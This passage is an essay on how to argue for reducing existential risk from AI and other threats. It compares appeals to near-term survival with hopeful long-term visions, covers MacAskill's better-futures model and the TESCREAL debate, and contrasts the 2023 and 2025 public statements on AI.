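Herd (2024), in *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist*, gives similar advice about AI, because he thinks most people barely care what might happen even twenty years from now. He has also noticed that people who say AI wouldn't kill anyone often believe human-level AI won't arrive in their lifetimes. He recommends discussing the timing first, since they aren't interested in the rest of the argument until they think it could affect them.

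Alexander and Herd's advice works only while the danger is near. If someone became convinced that an AI disaster would come in 2150, a campaigner could no longer persuade her by warning about her own death. He would have to ask her to care about people who aren't born yet, which they hoped to avoid.

Alexander's case also depends on his claim that longtermists and thoughtful short-termists rarely disagree in practice. To find a disagreement, he has to invent a choice between definitely lifting a billion people out of poverty and having a 1 per cent chance of preventing a war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the two options are equally good for someone who counts only the living, while a longtermist would much prefer the chance to prevent the war.

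He thinks real choices are rarely so close. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing the end of the world would save 7,000 lives in expectation, and he says saving that many through good global health charities would cost $30 million. He expects that the same amount spent on existential risk could probably reduce it by much more than one in a million. But if reducing the risk costs what Lewis estimated, bed nets would save far more living people for the same money, so a donor's choice would depend on whether she counts future people.

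MacAskill replied under Alexander's post that any agreement between the two groups about what to do is fragile, because it could end when circumstances change. He prefers to promote goals rather than the means of reaching them. For instance, people told to eat less meat for their health may switch from beef to chicken, which could make more animals suffer. Similarly, someone who joins the field only because she fears AI will kill her may leave if AI progress slows, while a longtermist would look for the next most useful thing to do.

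He also worries that some people who take AI seriously will want it sooner, because an AI powerful enough to kill them may also be powerful enough to keep them alive for centuries. Bostrom's break-even calculation shows how large a risk such a person might accept. A campaigner who appeals only to his listeners' own survival has no answer to someone who has made that calculation and finds the risk acceptable.

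MacAskill cites tests in which the group Rethink found that the educated public liked messages about longtermism and about existential risk equally well. The tests also give Alexander some support, because two of the three most popular messages were warnings, one about pandemics and other threats to humanity's future, and one about dangers that people's children or grandchildren might face. The third was about a good future for "the children of their children". None of the three depended on giving equal weight to someone in the year 30,000. The results suggest that people will think beyond their own lifetimes if the future includes a family they can picture.

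### What hopeful visions add

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller agrees with Alexander that danger gets people's attention, but he believes that those who already work on existential risk need hope for a good future to keep them going, because years of thinking about catastrophe can leave them exhausted or fatalistic. He also suspects that many members of the public would respond better to hope than to alarm, although he calls this an empirical question.

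But Miller warns against making that future sound too strange. Many religious people and conservatives would see nothing worth saving in a galaxy run by machines, and some might even prefer that humanity end soon and go to heaven. Because he is enthusiastic about the long-term future himself, he recommends describing one that people would recognise.

Herd accepts that people care more about a future when it is described vividly, but he has found it hard to describe one they like. When he tells people they won't have to work, they worry about how they would fill their time, and when he mentions much longer lives, younger people question how much longer they would want to live. He wonders whether a bad future would be easier to imagine, such as one in which people starve because they can't compete with AI for any job.

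Making people afraid of extinction can also do harm. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses an attack that some opponents of AI celebrated. It suggests the attack may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anger into political action. If so, anyone who tells the public that everyone might die also needs to offer peaceful, useful ways to act.

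Miller and Alexander may each be right about a different audience. A researcher who has worked on pandemics for ten years may need to imagine how her great-grandchildren will live, while a senator with five minutes may need to know only how many constituents could die. Problems arise if the senator later learns that the researcher left out something her real plans depend on.

### How much is lost if humanity survives

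MacAskill has a further reason for looking beyond survival, which has little to do with persuading people. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that more value may be at stake in how good the future is than in whether humanity survives. He calculates the expected value of the future by multiplying the chance that we survive this century by the value of the future if we do, measured as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future.

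MacAskill illustrates this with an 80 per cent chance of survival and a future worth 10 per cent of its potential:

- The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent of the best feasible future.
- Removing all risk to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent.
- Making the future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent.

The shortfall in quality is therefore 36 times the loss from non-survival. Raising the value of the future from 10 to 12.5 per cent of its potential would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

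On this model, the two losses are equal when the chance of survival equals the fraction of potential that we expect to reach if we survive. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks that without a moratorium, AI has about a 90 per cent chance of wiping out life on Earth this century. If he is right, and a surviving future would be worth 10 per cent of its potential, survival and quality are equally large problems. They are also equal for someone who puts both the chance of survival and the fraction of potential at 80 per cent.

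The second figure depends heavily on what a person values. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), which Tremlett hosted during the EA Forum's debate week, MacAskill described a happy and peaceful civilisation that stays in our solar system for five billion years. About 10²² stars are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to resources, this civilisation achieves less than one part in 10²² of what is possible. MacAskill finds that hard to believe, though he thinks the alternatives have serious problems too. Someone who thinks such a civilisation is nearly as good as any future could be will see much less to gain from improving on it.

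Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) also defines "survival" unusually in this model, as avoiding any outcome that would guarantee a future worth almost nothing (within 0.1 percentage points of zero). A permanent tyranny worth 1 per cent of the best future would therefore count as survival, while a takeover by AI that has no valuable experiences would not, even if it left humans alive.

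Much of the work that people describe as preventing extinction may have a different aim. MacAskill's co-author Fin Moorhouse puts the chance that intelligent life from Earth will die out this century at well below 1 per cent, partly because he expects that any AI that killed us would continue to exist. He suspects that most work on existential risk aims to avoid terrible outcomes for the world, whether or not they involve extinction.

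Forethought adds that a world that needs saving is probably in bad shape. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19 per cent of its potential, or badly run, with a 38 per cent risk and a future worth 1 per cent. If someone's work prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95 per cent chance that the world was badly run. The saved future is then worth 1.9 per cent of its potential on average, compared with 10 per cent before we knew that the world needed saving.

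These comparisons measure the size of the two problems, not how much good the next dollar would do. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is that it is much less clear how to improve the distant future than how to prevent a plague. Mogensen added in the symposium that changes to values and institutions may fade unless a lock-in makes them permanent. MacAskill thinks a lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction, but Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction is at least as likely.

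Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* acknowledges that its case "stands or falls" with how compelling the concrete actions are, but it lists only potential actions. That is a stronger reason to fund research into what might work than to take money away from vaccines, where people already know what to build.

### Why plans for a better future divide people

In the symposium, MacAskill agreed that preventing extinction attracts a broader coalition than trying to change the direction of the distant future. Most people want to live, so he expects support for survival to grow as the dangers become clearer. He also thinks improving the distant future is a better use of additional money because it is more neglected. A campaigner who needs a majority in parliament might focus on preventing extinction instead, because it has broader support.

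MacAskill supports his expectation by citing the value that the United States government puts on preventing a death. At that value, removing a 0.1 per cent risk to everyone in the country would be worth over $1 trillion. Tremlett doubts that the figure means much at this scale, since officials use it to choose between far smaller investments. Voters do seem to want to survive, but nobody has shown that they value removing such a risk at $1 trillion.

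People can agree on survival without agreeing on anything else, because almost any future they like requires it. Suppose a transhumanist values a galaxy of digital minds at 100 and a contented Earth at 5, while a conservationist values the Earth at 100 and the galaxy at nothing. Suppose also that the two futures are equally likely if humanity survives. Both people would work to reduce the risk of extinction, because cutting it by ten percentage points gains the transhumanist 5.25 and the conservationist 5. But they would work against each other over which future follows, because moving ten percentage points of probability from the Earth to the galaxy gains the transhumanist 9.5 and costs the conservationist 10.

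Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) explains why their disagreement may not be obvious yet. People with different values agree today on goods such as health and wealth, which help with almost any aim, but they may disagree more as technology lets them pursue their aims further. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support a new hospital. With far more advanced technology, the first might want to turn people into beings in something like continuous bliss, with few desires left to satisfy, and the second would be appalled.

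Some work on quality would also ask living people to give something up. Forethought expects active opposition to legal rights for AI systems, even if granting them turned out to be the correct choice, because many people would benefit from denying them. Even someone who wanted digital minds to flourish might hesitate to give them rights, because doing so could make humans a small minority in their own societies. And while a single country can stockpile protective equipment, rules for AI rights or space settlement may need international agreement.

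Tyler John, a philosopher who advises donors, said in the symposium that attempts to change humanity's long-term direction are "just longterm power grabs by people with a certain set of values". He called this view cynical and oversimplified, but said it was roughly his own. The charge is unfair to someone who wants to stop a dictator from taking permanent control, since that keeps power out of one person's hands, but it is fairer to someone who wants to settle now which kinds of minds will fill the galaxy.

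MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia" rather than a particular ideal future. In viatopia, existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions thoughtfully while many futures remain open. The transhumanist and the conservationist could both prefer this to losing, though each might fear that the other would win the later debate. Someone who thinks space settlement would spread terrible suffering has a stronger objection, because viatopia would leave open the future she most wants to prevent.

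Suffering-focused people can nevertheless support parts of MacAskill's programme. His model assumes that the future has positive value. If its value were −10 per cent, raising the chance of survival by ten percentage points would make things worse, but preventing cruelty would still help. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse explained that he and MacAskill left out bad futures to keep their argument focused, not because they consider such futures very unlikely or unimportant. This would somewhat reassure someone worried about suffering, but an appeal to make good futures even better still leaves out her main concern.

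The coalition may also be different when people vote on a specific policy. David Moss, another participant in the symposium, pointed out that promoting democracy might be more popular than reducing risks from AI, although his group's initial research didn't suggest this. If promoting democracy were more popular, a campaigner could win support for a better future by asking for fair elections, without yet discussing the future of the galaxy.

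### Whether talk of survival hides a larger aim

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked in existential risk research, argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the field's most influential approach combines transhumanism, longtermism and a utilitarian ethics that few people share. They called this approach "techno-utopian". They wanted researchers to study how humanity might die out separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. A biologist, for example, can estimate the danger from an engineered virus without deciding whether people should become posthuman. Cremer and Kemp also wanted policy recommendations to be more democratic.

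Torres is harsher in *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021), arguing that protecting "our potential" means subjugating nature, replacing humanity with posthumans, colonising the universe and filling it with simulated people. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru later coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of views they consider connected and dangerous: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation that people will soon create superhuman intelligence), cosmism (which is close to extropianism), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

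Brennan concedes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the label can be useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both expect a very strange future in which minds descended from ours could spread among the stars. An outsider could miss these shared assumptions, much as a medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats argue might not realise that both believe in elections.

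Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who accepts one of these views as if they accepted them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan also points out that large funders in the movement support both present and future people, and that ending technological innovation and economic growth, as Torres has called for, would itself demand enormous sacrifices.

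Brennan is right that wanting to prevent extinction doesn't make someone a transhumanist, since egoists, Thomists and art lovers have their own reasons to want it. The accusation of hiding transhumanist aims also can't be true of people such as Bostrom and More, who have published their hopes for a posthuman future for decades.

This objection has more force against the term "existential risk". Brennan says the term covers extinction or a greatly curtailed future, such as the dystopia in George Orwell's *1984*. Almost everyone wants to avoid that dystopia, so a reader who knew only this example could support preventing existential risk without realising that Bostrom's definition also counts contented stagnation as an existential catastrophe.

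Brennan gives two accounts of the quarrel. Brennan says the disagreement over whether AI or climate change deserves more attention is about facts and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Later, Brennan concludes that Torres's dispute with the others is entirely about what utopia should look like. The second account supports Cremer and Kemp, because if people disagree mainly about the future they want, they need to know which future a project is meant to serve.

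Campaigners don't need to explain the total view before asking for better ventilation in hospitals, because ventilation protects patients whatever the campaigners hope for the distant future. But someone who asks for a policy that makes sense only if the distant future outweighs the present should say so to the people who have to pay for it.

### What two public statements asked for

Two well-known statements about AI handle these disagreements differently. The first, which pollsters later put to the public, is a single sentence published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Its signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the companies building the most advanced systems.

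They didn't say what anyone should do about the danger. A signer could call for a ban, or keep building AI in the belief that her own company would be more careful than its rivals. They also didn't say whose extinction they meant. Sam Altman, who signed, had written in 2017 about humans merging with machines, and the sentence is compatible with a future in which everyone does. Most people in the table could sign it, including a successionist who feared that the first powerful AI would be a bad successor.

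The Future of Life Institute published the second statement in October 2025. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. Hinton and Bengio signed again. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who had advised Barack Obama, also signed. The heads of the three companies were not among the signatories when it appeared.

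Its introduction listed many concerns, including the loss of jobs, freedom, dignity and control as well as possible extinction, so someone who thought extinction very unlikely could sign because she feared for her livelihood. But the demand itself was much more specific than in 2023. An advocate of speed might refuse because older people would die waiting for scientists to agree, and a successionist might refuse because "controllably" seems to rule out machines that govern themselves.

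In Sunstein's terms, the 2023 signatories agreed on a principle without settling how to apply it, while the 2025 signatories agreed on a measure but not necessarily on their deeper reasons for it. Agreement on a measure is more useful to a legislator, who needs to know what to vote for. It also leaves hard questions unanswered, such as how governments would enforce the prohibition and what people should do with superintelligence once they can build it safely. The condition of public support at least gives people who didn't sign some say in the second question.

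A foundation can be similarly specific about the purpose of each project it funds. If it funds vaccine factories, refuges and research into space law, it can tell donors that the factories protect people now alive, the refuges are meant to keep humanity going after a disaster, and the legal research is meant to benefit a very long future. A donor who only wants to protect people now alive can then pay for the factories.
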